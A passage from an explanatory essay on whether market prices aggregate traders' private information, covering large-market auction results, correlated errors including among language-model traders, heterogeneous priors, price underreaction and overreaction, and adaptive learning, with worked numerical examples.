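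Reny and Perry then prove that a finite market comes close to this outcome if it has enough buyers and sellers and the permitted prices are close enough together. Buyers still bid a little less than they would if they couldn't affect the price, and sellers ask a little more, but the difference shrinks as the market grows. The theorem holds for almost all ways in which a good's value can depend on the signal and the state. It shows only that such an equilibrium exists. There is always another in which buyers bid nothing and nobody trades.

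Reny and Perry recount that in Paul Milgrom's 1981 auction model, adding bidders for a fixed number of units usually did not make the price fully revealing. Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 1997 that the number of units must grow as well.

Having many traders is also not enough if they differ too much. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2022), in *Strategic Foundations of Rational Expectations*, divide traders into several types and find that auctions can approximate the rational expectations equilibrium only under a condition that limits how much the types differ. The trading rules matter too. In *Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets* (Vives, 1988), firms with private information about demand choose how much to produce instead of submitting bids. Even very large markets like this generally fail to aggregate the firms' information efficiently, except possibly when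 unit costs don't depend on output.

New traders can even make the price less informative. Rostek and Weretka (2012), in *Price Inference in Small Markets*, study a double auction in which each trader has a noisy signal of what the good is worth to her personally. The traders' values are correlated, some pairs more strongly than others. In equilibrium, the price reveals the simple average of all the signals. This average contains everything a trader could learn from the others only if the correlation is the same for every pair. Otherwise, she would want to give more weight to the signals of traders whose values resemble hers, and a single price can't weight the signals differently for each trader.

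In one of Rostek and Weretka's examples, traders stand in a circle, and the correlation between two traders' values decreases with the distance between them. New traders make the circle larger. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours and falls by a fifth with each further step, and the noise in each signal has the same variance as the values. A trader is still uncertain after seeing her own signal, and the results below, calculated from their formulas, show how much of that uncertainty the price removes. For comparison, the second column keeps the correlation at 0.72 for all pairs.

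| Traders | Removed if every pair has a correlation of 0.72 | Removed on the circle | Average correlation on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 0.72 |
| 21 | 49% | 17% | 0.36 |
| 101 | 55% | 3% | 0.08 |

The large circle contains more useful information than the small one, but traders can't learn it from the price. A trader's neighbours still know as much about her value, but their signals now barely affect the average.

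Rostek and Weretka prove that when the average correlation is positive, an additional trader makes the price more informative if and only if the average correlation falls by no more than a threshold that depends on market size, the current correlation and the noise. This condition explains why the two auction models give different answers. In Reny and Perry's market, one state affects everybody's value, and all traders' signals are related to it in the same way, so a newcomer's signal is as relevant to each trader as anyone else's. On the circle, most newcomers are far from any given trader, so their signals provide little information about that trader's value. In a later paper, *Information and strategic behavior* (2015), Rostek and Weretka find that when traders' values are interdependent, market power doesn't necessarily decrease with the number of traders either.

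Neither model directly covers an Arrow security that everyone values only for its payoff. Reny and Perry's result for finite markets requires at least a small personal element in each trader's value, and Rostek and Weretka's auction has no equilibrium of the kind they study when all values are identical. But because an Arrow security pays every holder the same, newcomers can't make the price less useful to existing traders, as they do on the circle. They might if people used the security as insurance. A contract that pays if there is a flood is worth more to someone whose house is near the river, and adding traders from other regions could make the price less useful to her.

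### Errors that many traders share

So far, every trader's signal has had its own independent error. If traders rely on the same source, their mistakes don't cancel, and there is a limit to what they can know together, however many they are. Suppose the thousand traders all read one report that favours the true state 70% of the time, and each trader understands it correctly 75% of the time. A single trader's signal is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, as in the original example. She can't tell from her own record whether her errors are independent of other traders' errors.

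If the report favours A, about 750 traders will receive a signal for A. Their combined signals show beyond doubt what the report said, but the report is wrong 30% of the time, so the pooled posterior for A is 0.70. Ten traders, seven of them with signals for A, would already reach a posterior of 0.695, so the other 990 raise it by only about 0.005. If traders wrongly believed that the signals were independent, adding more of them would make them practically certain of A, but they would still be wrong 30% of the time.

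Kuhle adds this kind of shared error to Hellwig's market. Each trader has a private signal and also reads an analyst's report on the share, which each interprets slightly differently. The report's error then affects the price along with the random supply. If all traders interpreted the report the same way, they would know exactly how it had affected the price and could subtract that effect, but they can't because no trader knows precisely how the others interpreted it.

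In the earlier example, each trader's estimate had a standard deviation of 1.79. If the report's error and the traders' errors in reading it both have a standard deviation of 4, like the private signals, Kuhle's formulas give a standard deviation of about 1.64. The report helps only a little, even though infinitely many traders read it.

Kuhle then replaces the analyst with an AI chatbot. Before the market opens, every trader asks the chatbot a question that depends on her private signal. The chatbot infers the signals from the questions, averages them and learns the payoff exactly, because random supply affects prices but not questions. Two possible questions are enough. If traders with signals below some level ask one and everybody else asks the other, the chatbot can work out the payoff from the share who ask each. It then publishes its estimate, which traders again read with independent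 errors. In the example, the standard deviation of their estimates drops to 0.94. Traders trade more aggressively on the chatbot's answer because it has no shared error, and this brings more information into the price.

This result depends on strong assumptions. A single chatbot knows how questions relate to signals, processes them perfectly and reports honestly. Traders reveal what they know without considering whether they will lose their advantage. The errors in their own signals must also be independent, since the chatbot can't average out a mistake that they all make. If its answers share an error, such as a hallucination (a false statement that the chatbot presents as fact), it is no better than an analyst whose report contains the same error. Kuhle also points out that the owner of a dominant chatbot could profit by occasionally giving a misleading answer, or deliberately add errors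 to keep its advantage. So the model mainly shows that a platform could combine information better than a price can, and gives little reason to expect that a platform would share the results.

Experiments suggest that language models do make many of the same mistakes. If n forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

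n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Forecasters with correlation ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand forecasters are worth slightly fewer than ten independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small language model that traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70% of the time.

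Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Across different model families, the correlation was 0.40, so ten traders count as about 2.2 independent ones. But the copies had no private evidence, so their market had little to aggregate. The questions also test common misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from similar text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that copies of a model don't count as separate opinions more strongly than the claim that language models can't combine separate evidence.

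*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compares the simulated trades of 21 pairs of models after removing the part that responds to the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value. The remaining parts are more strongly correlated when the two models are more capable. Adding traders that run on different models may therefore improve the price's accuracy less as the models become more capable, unless the traders also have different information.

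## What happens when traders start from different priors?

If traders have different priors, sharing all their evidence no longer makes them agree. Suppose Ann's prior probability for A is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.8, and both see one signal for A with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ann's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. Ben's rise from 4 to 6, a probability of 0.857. If they see all ten signals from the original example, seven for A and three for B, they end up at 0.835 and 0.953. Bayes' rule multiplies both traders' odds by the same ratio, so Ben's odds are always four times Ann's.

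When traders start from different priors, there is no single pooled posterior for the price to equal. But the price can still reveal the evidence in the ten signals, which in this example multiplies anyone's odds by 5.06. Each trader, or an outsider, could apply this factor to her own prior odds. To work out the factor from the price, she mainly needs to know the other traders' priors.

### When traders know each other's priors

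If Ben announces 0.857 and Ann knows that he started at 0.8, she can divide his current odds of 6 by his prior odds of 4 and learn that his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. They have pooled their information, although they still disagree about A.

The same thing can happen in a market. Suppose five of the ten traders start at 0.5 and five at 0.8, everybody knows this, and all have CARA utility and equal risk tolerance. Without any signals, the odds implied by the price are the geometric average of the traders' odds, √(1 × 4) = 2. There is a fully revealing equilibrium in which the odds implied by the price are always twice what the signals alone would support. With seven signals for A, the implied odds are 10.1, which corresponds to a price of 0.910. Anyone who knows the rule can halve these odds to recover the 5.06 supported by the signals alone.

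Traders with different priors keep betting, unlike traders with a common prior. At a price of 0.910, those who started at 0.8 buy from those who started at 0.5. Each buyer's log odds exceed the price's by log 2, so she buys about 0.69/c securities, where c is her risk aversion. She would buy the same number if only three signals favoured A, because the signals shift her log odds and the price's equally and leave the gap created by the priors unchanged.

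Hal Varian analysed a share market of this kind in 1989. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, describe his model as a generalisation of Grossman's. Varian's traders also have CARA utility and different priors, and they learn each other's information from the price. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds more generally that trade follows the direction of disagreement, not of private information. If a trade can benefit both sides, a trade in the same direction can still benefit both after they swap information. A trade in the opposite direction can't, provided that they take full advantage of their disagreement.

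Morris (2024) shows that the converse of the no-trade theorem also holds, so a common prior is both necessary and sufficient for risk-neutral people not to bet against each other. Ann and Ben, for example, have different priors, so before they see any evidence, each expects to gain 0.15 from a bet at a price of 0.65.

Different opinions about A explain why people start betting, but not why they continue. Once Ann and Ben have bet as much as they want, the no-trade theorem applies again, so a new signal that both interpret the same way gives them no reason to trade. Steady trading on news requires something more, such as disagreement about what the news means. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) works out how no-trade results depend on the differences between traders' priors.

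### When traders don't know each other's priors

Suppose Ann, who is still at 0.5, hears Ben say 0.60. She thinks he is equally likely to be a neutral person who started at 1/2 and saw one signal for A, or an opinionated person who started at 0.60 and saw none. A neutral Ben would say 0.60 with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. An opinionated Ben would say it in either case. The likelihood ratio of his statement is therefore

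(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14,

and Ann moves only to 0.533. She would have moved to 0.60 if she had known that he was neutral.

The problem is much worse in a market. If ten traders all believe 0.60 and don't learn from the price, the price is 0.60 whatever the source of their beliefs. A neutral outsider should raise her probability for A to 0.983 if all ten beliefs came from independent signals, and leave it at 0.5 if they were all just opinions.

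A large market solves this problem only if traders' priors vary independently around an average that people know. The variations then cancel out, and the price again reveals the signals. An unknown average prior has the same effect as systematic noise. In the market with a thousand traders, a price of 0.52 can result from neutral priors and 600 signals for A, which make A practically certain. The same price can also result from an average prior of 0.54 and only 400 signals for A, which make B practically certain. So a shared bias of four percentage points, which might go unnoticed, is enough to reverse the correct conclusion from the price.

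Further communication can separate opinions from evidence. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2009) model people with different priors and private information who repeatedly announce their beliefs. They find that all the private information eventually comes out if the priors are correlated, because a person's reaction to others can then reveal her prior. If Ann is an optimist, she will suspect that Ben is one too, so she will treat a high estimate from him as weaker evidence than she would if she were neutral. Her second announcement therefore helps others work out how much of her first was opinion. If priors are independent, her own prior tells her nothing about Ben's, so her reaction doesn't provide this clue.

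### Would traders believe the equilibrium price map?

When priors differ, the equilibrium price map depends on every trader's beliefs, and it may contradict what a trader thinks the others believe. Peter Bossaerts raised this problem in *Rational Expectations when Priors are Inconsistent* (1997). Anderson (2020), in *Essays on Perfect Foresight in Asset Pricing*, develops it in a chapter based on joint work with Bossaerts.

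Their introductory example is ice cream, which producers have to make before they know the weather. Someone who thinks sunshine is unlikely should expect little production, and so a very high price if the sun shines. But if most producers expect sunshine, the correct map from weather to prices gives a moderate price for a sunny day.

A simplified version of their first model shows where the contradiction comes from. At price p, customers buy u − p units, where u depends on the weather. There are two groups of producers, and each supplies as many units as the price it expects. The first group expects u to be λ₁ and the second expects λ₂. If each group's best guess is that the other group shares its expectation, the equilibrium map is

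p = u − (λ₁ + λ₂)/3.

Suppose the first group expects u to be 60. The map then gives an expected price of 60 − 40 = 20, so this group supplies 20 units. A member can check the map by predicting the other group's supply. If she thinks the other group also expects a price of 20, she predicts a total supply of 40 and a price of 20, which matches the map.

Suppose she thinks the second group expects u to be 60 but mistakenly believes that the first group expects 120. Using the map, the second group would expect a price of 60 − 180/3 = 0 and supply nothing. She would then calculate a price of 60 − 20 = 40, twice the price the map gives. She has to abandon either her beliefs about the second group or the map, and if she abandons the map, the equilibrium breaks down.

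Anderson finds the same conflict in a market where speculators infer each other's signals from the price. It doesn't arise if traders are right about each other's beliefs, but he doubts that they would be right about opinions they can't observe while disagreeing about facts they can check, such as dividends. He adds that real traders also see orders and trading volume, which might help them work out what others believe.

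The objection is strongest if traders have to derive the map from theory. They might instead learn it from past prices without knowing anyone's opinions, as the next section discusses. But this requires the mix of opinions to stay similar from one market to the next.

### Why limited wealth makes prices underreact

Prices can respond too little to evidence even when it is public and everybody interprets it correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen begin with risk-neutral traders who hold equal numbers of securities for A and B and cannot borrow. Suppose their priors range evenly from 0 to 1, and wealth is unrelated to priors. Before any evidence arrives, the price is 0.50 and half the money is on each side. Then the ten signals become public, which would move somebody with a prior of 1/2 to 0.835. The price can't follow her, for these reasons:

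1. If the price did rise to 0.835, people with priors above 1/2 would still prefer A, and those with priors below 1/2 would still prefer B.
2. An optimist who owns 100 securities of each kind can exchange those for B and end up with 100/p securities for A. At a price of 0.50 she would have 200, but at 0.835 she would have only about 120. A pessimist could now have about 606 securities for B instead of 200.
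3. The optimists would therefore want only 60% of the existing securities for A, and the pessimists would want three times as many securities for B as exist.
4. The price of A has to fall until enough pessimists switch sides. It settles at 0.692, where everyone with a prior above 0.308 buys A.

The price equals the belief of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between A and B. The evidence changes who that trader is, from someone with a prior of 0.5 to someone with a prior of 0.308. Good news about A always makes the marginal trader someone who was initially more sceptical of A, which offsets part of the news's effect on the price.

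The more widely priors vary, the stronger this effect is. In the example that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, a number γ measures how closely priors cluster around 1/2, and

log odds of the price = γ/(1 + γ) × log likelihood ratio of the evidence.

With evenly spread priors, γ is 1 and the price moves half the distance it should on the log odds scale. If γ is 4, the price moves 80% of that distance and reaches 0.785.

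Underreaction doesn't depend on risk neutrality or a ban on borrowing. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it also occurs when traders become less risk-averse as they get richer, as long as each trader starts with equal numbers of securities for A and B. A higher price of A makes the people who want to buy it effectively poorer, so they take smaller risks, while those betting on B become effectively richer and take larger ones. With CARA utility, risk aversion doesn't change with wealth, so the price reacts fully. The same ten signals and evenly spread priors lead to three different prices.

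| Traders | Price before the evidence | Price after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CARA utility | 0.50 | 0.835 |
| Log utility | 0.50 | 0.749 |
| Risk-neutral with limited wealth | 0.50 | 0.692 |

In their 2009 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the price also underreacts in a rational expectations equilibrium, so learning from the price doesn't remove the underreaction. Someone who knows how the price forms can still recover the evidence from it. If priors are evenly spread and traders are risk-neutral, squaring the price's odds of 2.25 gives 5.06, the odds that the evidence supports.

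An outsider with a prior of 1/2 would expect further good news about A when the price is 0.692, so she would expect the price to keep rising. Ottaviani and Sørensen offer this as an explanation of momentum, the tendency of prices that have risen to rise further. In their model, momentum eventually gives way to a reversal. They also cite Michela Verardo's finding that momentum profits are larger for shares about which beliefs differ more. This fits their theory, but also other theories of disagreement. Prices would instead overreact if risk aversion increased somewhat with wealth, and they may neither overreact nor underreact if traders already own very different amounts in the two states.

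### Can prices be wrong when traders are right on average?

Kyle and colleagues get momentum without any effect of wealth. Their traders have CARA utility and can infer the average of the other traders' signals from the price, but each believes her own signals are more precise than everyone else's. The 2023 version of their paper gives the example of a share that all traders value at $30. Each trader thinks the others have relied too much on their own signals and will lower their valuations when new signals arrive. She therefore wants to sell at $30 and buy back later for less. Because all the traders want to do this, the price immediately drops below $30.

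Their two-period model shows how large the effect is when traders look only one period ahead. Suppose N traders expected a value of $20 before they saw any signals. Let h be the precision that each attributes to her own signals and l the precision she attributes to other people's, both relative to the precision of the prior. The price then makes only a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/N)(√h − √l)² / (1 + 2(h + (N − 1)l))

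of the move from $20 to $30. With ten traders, h = 1 and l = 0.25, this is 0.97, so the price is $29.70. The gap is small here, but it increases with disagreement, and Kyle and colleagues find a stronger effect when trading continues indefinitely.

In their 2016 draft, Kyle and colleagues describe a second reason for underreaction, which applies even if nobody plans to trade again. In their model, a trader weights a signal by the square root of the precision he believes it has. If h is 1 and l is 0.25, a signal's owner gives it a weight of 1 and the nine other traders each give it 0.5, for an average of 0.55. Suppose the true precision of every signal is 0.325, the average of the ten traders' beliefs. The correct weight is then √0.325, or about 0.57, so the price reacts about 3.5% too little even though traders are right about precision on average.

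This contradicts the intuition behind Muth's argument that individual errors have little effect if they cancel out, because errors about precision can cancel out while the price errors they cause do not. In the model, guessing about other people's opinions makes prices less volatile, whereas Keynes expected it to make them more volatile. When Kyle and colleagues calibrate the model, returns show momentum over one to two years and reversal over longer periods, as they do in actual share markets.

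### Does enough evidence bring agreement?

Ann and Ben's beliefs get closer as they see more evidence, even though the ratio of their odds never changes. After 60 signals for A and 40 for B, Ann gives A a probability of 0.9997 and Ben gives it 0.9999. In their 1962 work on the merging of opinions, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved more generally that if two people see the same evidence indefinitely, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their predictions almost certainly converge.

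The condition is necessary because if Ann started with a probability of 0 for A, no signal could raise it, since multiplying odds of 0 by any number gives 0. The condition also requires that neither person rule out a pattern of signals that the other considers possible.

Traders can agree about future signals and still disagree about A. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, 2016) studies people who are unsure how to interpret the signals they share. For example, Ann and Ben might read an endless series of reports from a source they think has an 80% chance of being reliable, meaning right 60% of the time, and a 20% chance of being misleading, meaning right only 40% of the time. They eventually find that 60% of the reports favour A. Either A is true and the source is reliable, or B is true and the source is misleading.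 Ann's prior for A is 0.5, so she weighs these explanations in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2 and gives A a probability of 0.80. Ben's prior is 0.8, so his ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2 and his probability is 0.94. They now agree about what future reports will look like, but those reports can't bring them any closer on A.

In this example, less doubt about the source would mean less disagreement, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny amount of doubt can leave people with large disagreements. Suppose Ann and Ben were almost certain that the reports would be right about 80% of the time, but only 55% of them favour A. Either A is true and the reports are right 55% of the time, or B is true and they are right 45% of the time. Ann and Ben had both considered these explanations very unlikely, but Ann may have thought the first ten times as likely as the second, while Ben thought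 the opposite. Whether such disagreement survives as doubt becomes very small depends on how quickly the probabilities they assign to different accuracies fall as those accuracies get further from 80%.

This long-run question hardly matters for many prediction markets. A presidential election happens once, and the contract expires before differences in priors have had time to disappear. Traders with worse beliefs may lose money and influence over the price even if they never change their minds, but this also takes many bets.

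### Does rationality require a common prior?

Morris writes in *Trade and Information* that until the 1960s, economists talked about different beliefs without separating information from priors. This changed in the 1970s with John Harsanyi's model of incomplete information and the theories of asymmetric information. Economists have since disagreed about whether rational people can have different priors.

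Robert Aumann argues that rational traders can't have different priors because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. If Ann and Ben have seen exactly the same things, it is hard to see what could justify Ben's greater confidence in A. Morris objects that in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, both utilities and probabilities come from a person's own preferences. Savage's conditions require Ann to be consistent, but don't require her to agree with Ben about probabilities any more than about ice cream. One could reply that A will turn out to be true or false, whereas a taste for ice cream can't be wrong. This gives Ann a good reason to care about accuracy, but no way to determine which prior is accurate.

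Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to derive a common prior from consistency alone, by asking where people think their priors came from. Suppose a coin toss gave Ann a prior of 0.5 for an event A and Ben a prior of 0.8, and the opposite result would have swapped them. Hanson requires Ann's prior to be the one she would reach if she began without knowing who would get which prior and then learned the result of the toss. She must therefore think A has probability 0.5 given this result and 0.8 given the opposite result. But the coin has nothing to do with A, so these two probabilities should be equal.

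Ann can keep her prior only if she thinks the toss somehow tends to give her a higher prior when A is more likely. She must also think that Ben's prior has no such connection to A, except through its correlation with hers. Ben must believe the reverse. Hanson argues that the same problem arises if people are optimistic because of their genes, since ordinary inheritance doesn't make people more likely to get a gene for optimism when optimism is justified.

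This is a strong argument against keeping a prior that one regards as an accident of birth. It is weaker against someone who rejects the requirement and sees her prior as the starting point of her reasoning, with no earlier point of view from which to judge it. The argument also doesn't determine whether Ann and Ben should settle on 0.5, 0.8 or some other number, so two people who accept it may still disagree until they find a way to choose.

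Another, more practical objection is that a theory with arbitrary priors can explain anything. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects this and looks for results that hold without a common prior. For instance, Ann and Ben's odds must stay in the ratio of four to one as long as they interpret their shared evidence in the same way. *Beauty Contests Under Private Information and Diverse Beliefs* makes the same objection to private information, arguing that economists can use it to prove anything because nobody can observe it. It also sees no reason to assume that people have private information about aggregates such as the combined profits of large companies. That argument is weaker for an election or a single firm, where some people clearly know more than others.

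Even if rationality requires a common prior, a trader with a different prior still affects the price. To interpret a price of 0.60, an outsider has to know the priors traders actually hold, even if those priors are irrational.

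## Can traders learn to read prices correctly?

Traders may be able to learn what a price means from past markets instead of working it out from theory. Suppose the ten-trader market for A has run thousands of times, and the traders relied only on their own signals each time. Someone who recorded the prices and outcomes would find that A occurred in 83.5% of the markets with a price of 0.54. She could then read that price correctly without knowing how many traders there are, how accurate their signals are or what priors they hold.

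The record works only as long as few traders use it. If all ten trust it, they all want to buy at 0.52 or 0.54 and sell at 0.48. The only price in the record that can clear the market is 0.50, where the record gives A a probability of exactly 1/2. The market clears there however many signals favour A, so traders can no longer learn anything from the price.

The right way to read a price therefore depends on how other traders read it. An economist studying the market from outside doesn't have this problem, because his conclusions don't affect prices. Thomas Sargent, whom Norman quotes, writes that people inside the market "aim at moving targets", since what they learn changes their decisions and therefore the data.

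### Learning within an equilibrium

In 1987, Margaret Bray and David Kreps asked what traders can learn if the market is already in a rational expectations equilibrium but they don't know everything about each other. QuantEcon works through an example in which two traders meet every period in the share market described earlier, where the return is a signal s plus noise with variance σ². Only one of them sees the signal. The uninformed trader knows how the market works but not the informed trader's risk tolerance, θ. If the informed trader holds X shares at a price of p, each possible value of θ implies a different signal:

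s = p + σ²X/θ.

Suppose the variance is 1 and the informed trader holds 4/3 shares. The signal must then be 0.67 above the price if his tolerance is 2, or 1.33 above it if his tolerance is 1. Once the uninformed trader sees the return, she gives more weight to the tolerances that make this return likely. In a simulation with a true tolerance of 2, she first considered all values from 0.5 to 4 equally likely, and over 200 periods her belief narrowed to values around 2.

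Bray and Kreps prove that a Bayesian trader's beliefs in such an equilibrium always settle down, except in cases she initially considered impossible. For her beliefs to settle on the truth, small changes in them must also have only small effects on her demand, and different values of θ must produce different patterns of prices. The second condition fails if there are two informed traders, because the price depends only on the sum of their tolerances. This failure is harmless because she needs only the sum to infer the signal.

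The main limitation is that the trader already knows, for every possible θ, which price map the equilibrium would produce, including the effect of her own learning on prices. Bray and Kreps call this learning within an equilibrium, as opposed to learning about one. Bayes' rule can only shift weight between the maps she has considered. QuantEcon cites a 1982 example by Blume and Easley in which traders become certain of a wrong model because none of them had considered the right one.

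Considering every possibility doesn't help either, as an example from Blume and Easley shows. Someone who thinks all infinite sequences of heads and tails are equally likely will still give heads a probability of 1/2 after seeing a million heads in a row. Similarly, a trader can't learn anything from past prices unless she assumes some stable relationship between prices and information. Blume and Easley see a dilemma here. If economists let traders consider a realistically wide range of possibilities, they can prove only that a trader expects her beliefs to converge somewhere. If they narrow the range enough to guarantee that she learns the truth, they are making the kind of arbitrary assumption that Bayesian learning was supposed to replace.

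### Learning from averages and regressions

Economists can instead assume that people follow a plausible rule of thumb and work out where it leads. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* presents a simple version of a 1982 model by Bray, in which today's price depends on the price that people expect tomorrow:

price = a + b × expected price + random shock.

People forecast that the next price will equal the average of past prices. If a is 5 and b is 0.7, a forecast of 16.67 is correct on average, because 5 + 0.7 × 16.67 = 16.67. Suppose people start with a forecast of 8. Without shocks, the price is 10.6, which becomes the next forecast and leads to a price of 12.4. The average of these two prices is 11.5, which leads to a price of 13.1, and so on. Bray proved that the forecast converges to rational expectations with probability 1 if b is below 1. If b is above 1, raising the forecast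 by one unit raises the price by more than one unit, so the forecast never catches up with the price.

Convergence can be very slow. In this example, without shocks, the forecast is about 15.0 after 100 periods and 15.8 after 1,000. People also make avoidable mistakes. Averaging is sensible if prices fluctuate around a fixed level, but here the level keeps rising as people learn, so an outsider who knew their rule could forecast better. If everybody adopted the outsider's method, prices would behave differently and the method would no longer be right. Repeating this correction forever leads back to the equilibrium of Bray and Kreps, in which people already know the price map.

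People can also learn by running regressions. In Bray and Savin (1986), *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, people predict a price by regressing past prices on an observable variable. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least-Squares Learning in Environments with Hidden State Variables*, allow groups to have different private information, and each group runs regressions on the variables it can see. Let β be the coefficients that people currently use. Acting on β generates new data, and S(β) are the coefficients that would fit those data best. In a rational expectations equilibrium, β equals S(β).

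Marcet and Sargent show that, over time, people's estimates drift in the direction S(β) − β. If this drift pushes estimates away from the equilibrium in some direction, they converge to it with probability zero. In Bray's model, S(β) = a + bβ, so the drift leads towards the equilibrium exactly when b is below 1.

To guarantee convergence in general, Marcet and Sargent also assume that people ignore data that would move their estimates too far from the equilibrium, which is hard to do without knowing where the equilibrium is. Even after convergence, people's forecasts are only as good as the variables in their regressions allow, so the price may still reveal much less than the pooled signals would.

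### When experienced traders retire

In Bray's model, people never forget a past price. In *Learning from Experience in the Stock Market*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, Nakov and Nuño (2012) consider what happens if they do. In their model, 0.4% of traders retire each month, so the average career lasts about 20 years. Their successors inherit their shares but not their knowledge. A new trader starts with the correct beliefs, gives them as much weight as four years of data, and then learns only from the prices and dividends she sees herself.

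As a result, the price never settles. In simulations of more than four centuries, the median price soon gets close to the rational expectations price. But 95% of simulated prices range from half to one and a half times that level, and the range doesn't narrow. When the price has risen recently, newer traders expect it to keep rising, because recent months make up much of their experience. Their purchases push it up further, which also makes older traders more optimistic. Eventually each optimist reaches an investment limit. They can then afford fewer shares at a higher price, so the price has to fall to attract less optimistic buyers. These cycles occur even if dividends grow at a constant rate.

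As a group, the traders learn roughly like one person who reduces the weight of old data by 0.4% a month, so each observation loses half its influence in about 14 years. If nobody retires, the price converges to the rational expectations price, but after a century of trading the median price is still 20% to 30% too high.

The speed of convergence depends on the model's assumptions, and it is faster if traders start with more confidence in their initial beliefs. All traders see the same data, so the model covers learning how prices behave but not inferring private signals from them. The model's cycles should be less of a problem for Arrow securities, because their prices can't exceed 1 and they pay out once the state is known.

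### Traders who neglect what prices reveal

More experience may not help if traders misread prices in the same way every time. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2017), in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, study "cursed" traders, who don't fully appreciate that the price reflects other people's information. A number χ measures the problem, from 0 for a rational trader to 1 for one who doesn't learn from the price at all. A trader's estimate of the payoff is

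(1 − χ) × rational estimate + χ × estimate from her own signal alone.

If all traders are alike and their only information is private, the price is the same mixture of the fully revealing price and the average of their private estimates. In the earlier example from Grossman's model, the nine signals together supported an estimate of 102, while the private estimates averaged 100.4. If χ is 1/2, the price is 101.2, ignoring the discount for risk. The price reacts too little to the signals because each one fully affects only the trader who received it. This underreaction is another possible source of momentum.

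Public news has too much influence on the price. Suppose the nine traders also read a public report that is as accurate as one of their signals. If they pooled all their information, they would give the report a weight of 1/19. Fully cursed traders give it 1/11, because each of them uses only the report and her own signal instead of all ten pieces of evidence.

The price also reacts too little in the model of Kyle and colleagues, but there the reason is that traders distrust each other's signals, whereas cursed traders overlook them. Publishing everyone's signals would be one way to tell the two explanations apart. Cursed traders would then agree and stop trading, while traders who knowingly discount each other's signals would trade as much as before.

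Market size provides another test of whether traders are cursed or merely overconfident about their own signals. Volume per trader rises with the number of traders if they are cursed, but falls towards zero if they are overconfident, because each trader then realises that the price in a large market contains far more information than her own signal.

### Traders who forget that others learn too

*Expectations and Learning from Prices* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2024) describes a mistake called partial equilibrium thinking, which makes prices overreact. An uninformed trader sees Apple's share price rise, infers that informed traders have good news, and buys. She doesn't realise that other uninformed traders are doing the same and that their purchases caused part of the rise, so she thinks the news is better than it is.

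They analyse a market for shares, but the effect is easier to calculate for an Arrow security. Suppose that all traders have CARA utility, equal risk tolerance and a prior of 1/2. A fraction φ of them have seen evidence for A with a log likelihood ratio of ℓ, and the rest infer a value ℓ̃ from the price. The log odds of the price, L(p), are the average of the traders' log odds:

L(p) = φℓ + (1 − φ)ℓ̃.

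But each uninformed trader thinks that all the other uninformed traders are still at 1/2, with log odds of 0. She therefore believes that L(p) = φℓ̃ and infers that ℓ̃ = L(p)/φ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

L(p) = φ²ℓ / (2φ − 1).

Given the original ten signals, the price should be 0.835, but it is 0.849 if 80% of traders are informed and 0.949 if 60% are. As the informed fraction falls towards one half, the price rises towards 1, even though the evidence and each uninformed trader's mistake stay the same.

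The error grows this quickly because uninformed traders buy more when the price rises. Their purchases raise the price further, which they take as more good news. If too few traders are informed, this buying outweighs the selling by informed traders, and the market no longer has a stable equilibrium.

In Bastianello and Fontanier's share market, the threshold also depends on how precise the signal is, and is about 41% if the signal is as precise as the prior. Suppose traders initially expect a payoff of 100 and the signal is 110, so the price should be 105, ignoring risk. The model's formula gives a price of 110 if half the traders are informed and about 208 if 42% are.

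Thinking further ahead doesn't always solve the problem. Traders could allow for the fact that others learn from the price, then for the fact that others do the same, and so on. Bastianello and Fontanier find that this reasoning approaches the rational expectations equilibrium only if more than half the traders are informed. But larger price errors make information more profitable, so if it isn't too expensive, enough traders will buy it to keep the equilibrium stable. Prices can still be far off, though. Their *Partial Equilibrium Thinking, Extrapolation, and Bubbles* (2024) shows how a shock that increases uncertainty can cause this kind of thinking to produce a bubble and then a crash.

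Bastianello and Fontanier cite four experiments in which people infer too little from what others do, and four in which they infer too much because they underestimate how much others are learning. They also cite evidence that less wealthy American households sell when the stock market falls, while wealthier ones buy. This fits their theory if wealthier households are better informed, but poorer households may also sell in a downturn because they need the money. If some traders in a market infer too little and others infer too much, their errors might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

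### Traders who rely on a learning algorithm

An algorithm might avoid these mistakes, since it can estimate what a price means directly from data. Ellis and colleagues test this idea in theory by replacing the Bayesian traders in Hellwig's share market with traders who use a Chow-Liu tree, a machine learning method from 1968. Each trader has a large set of past data on the share's value, its price and her own signal. The method simplifies the relationships between these variables in three steps:

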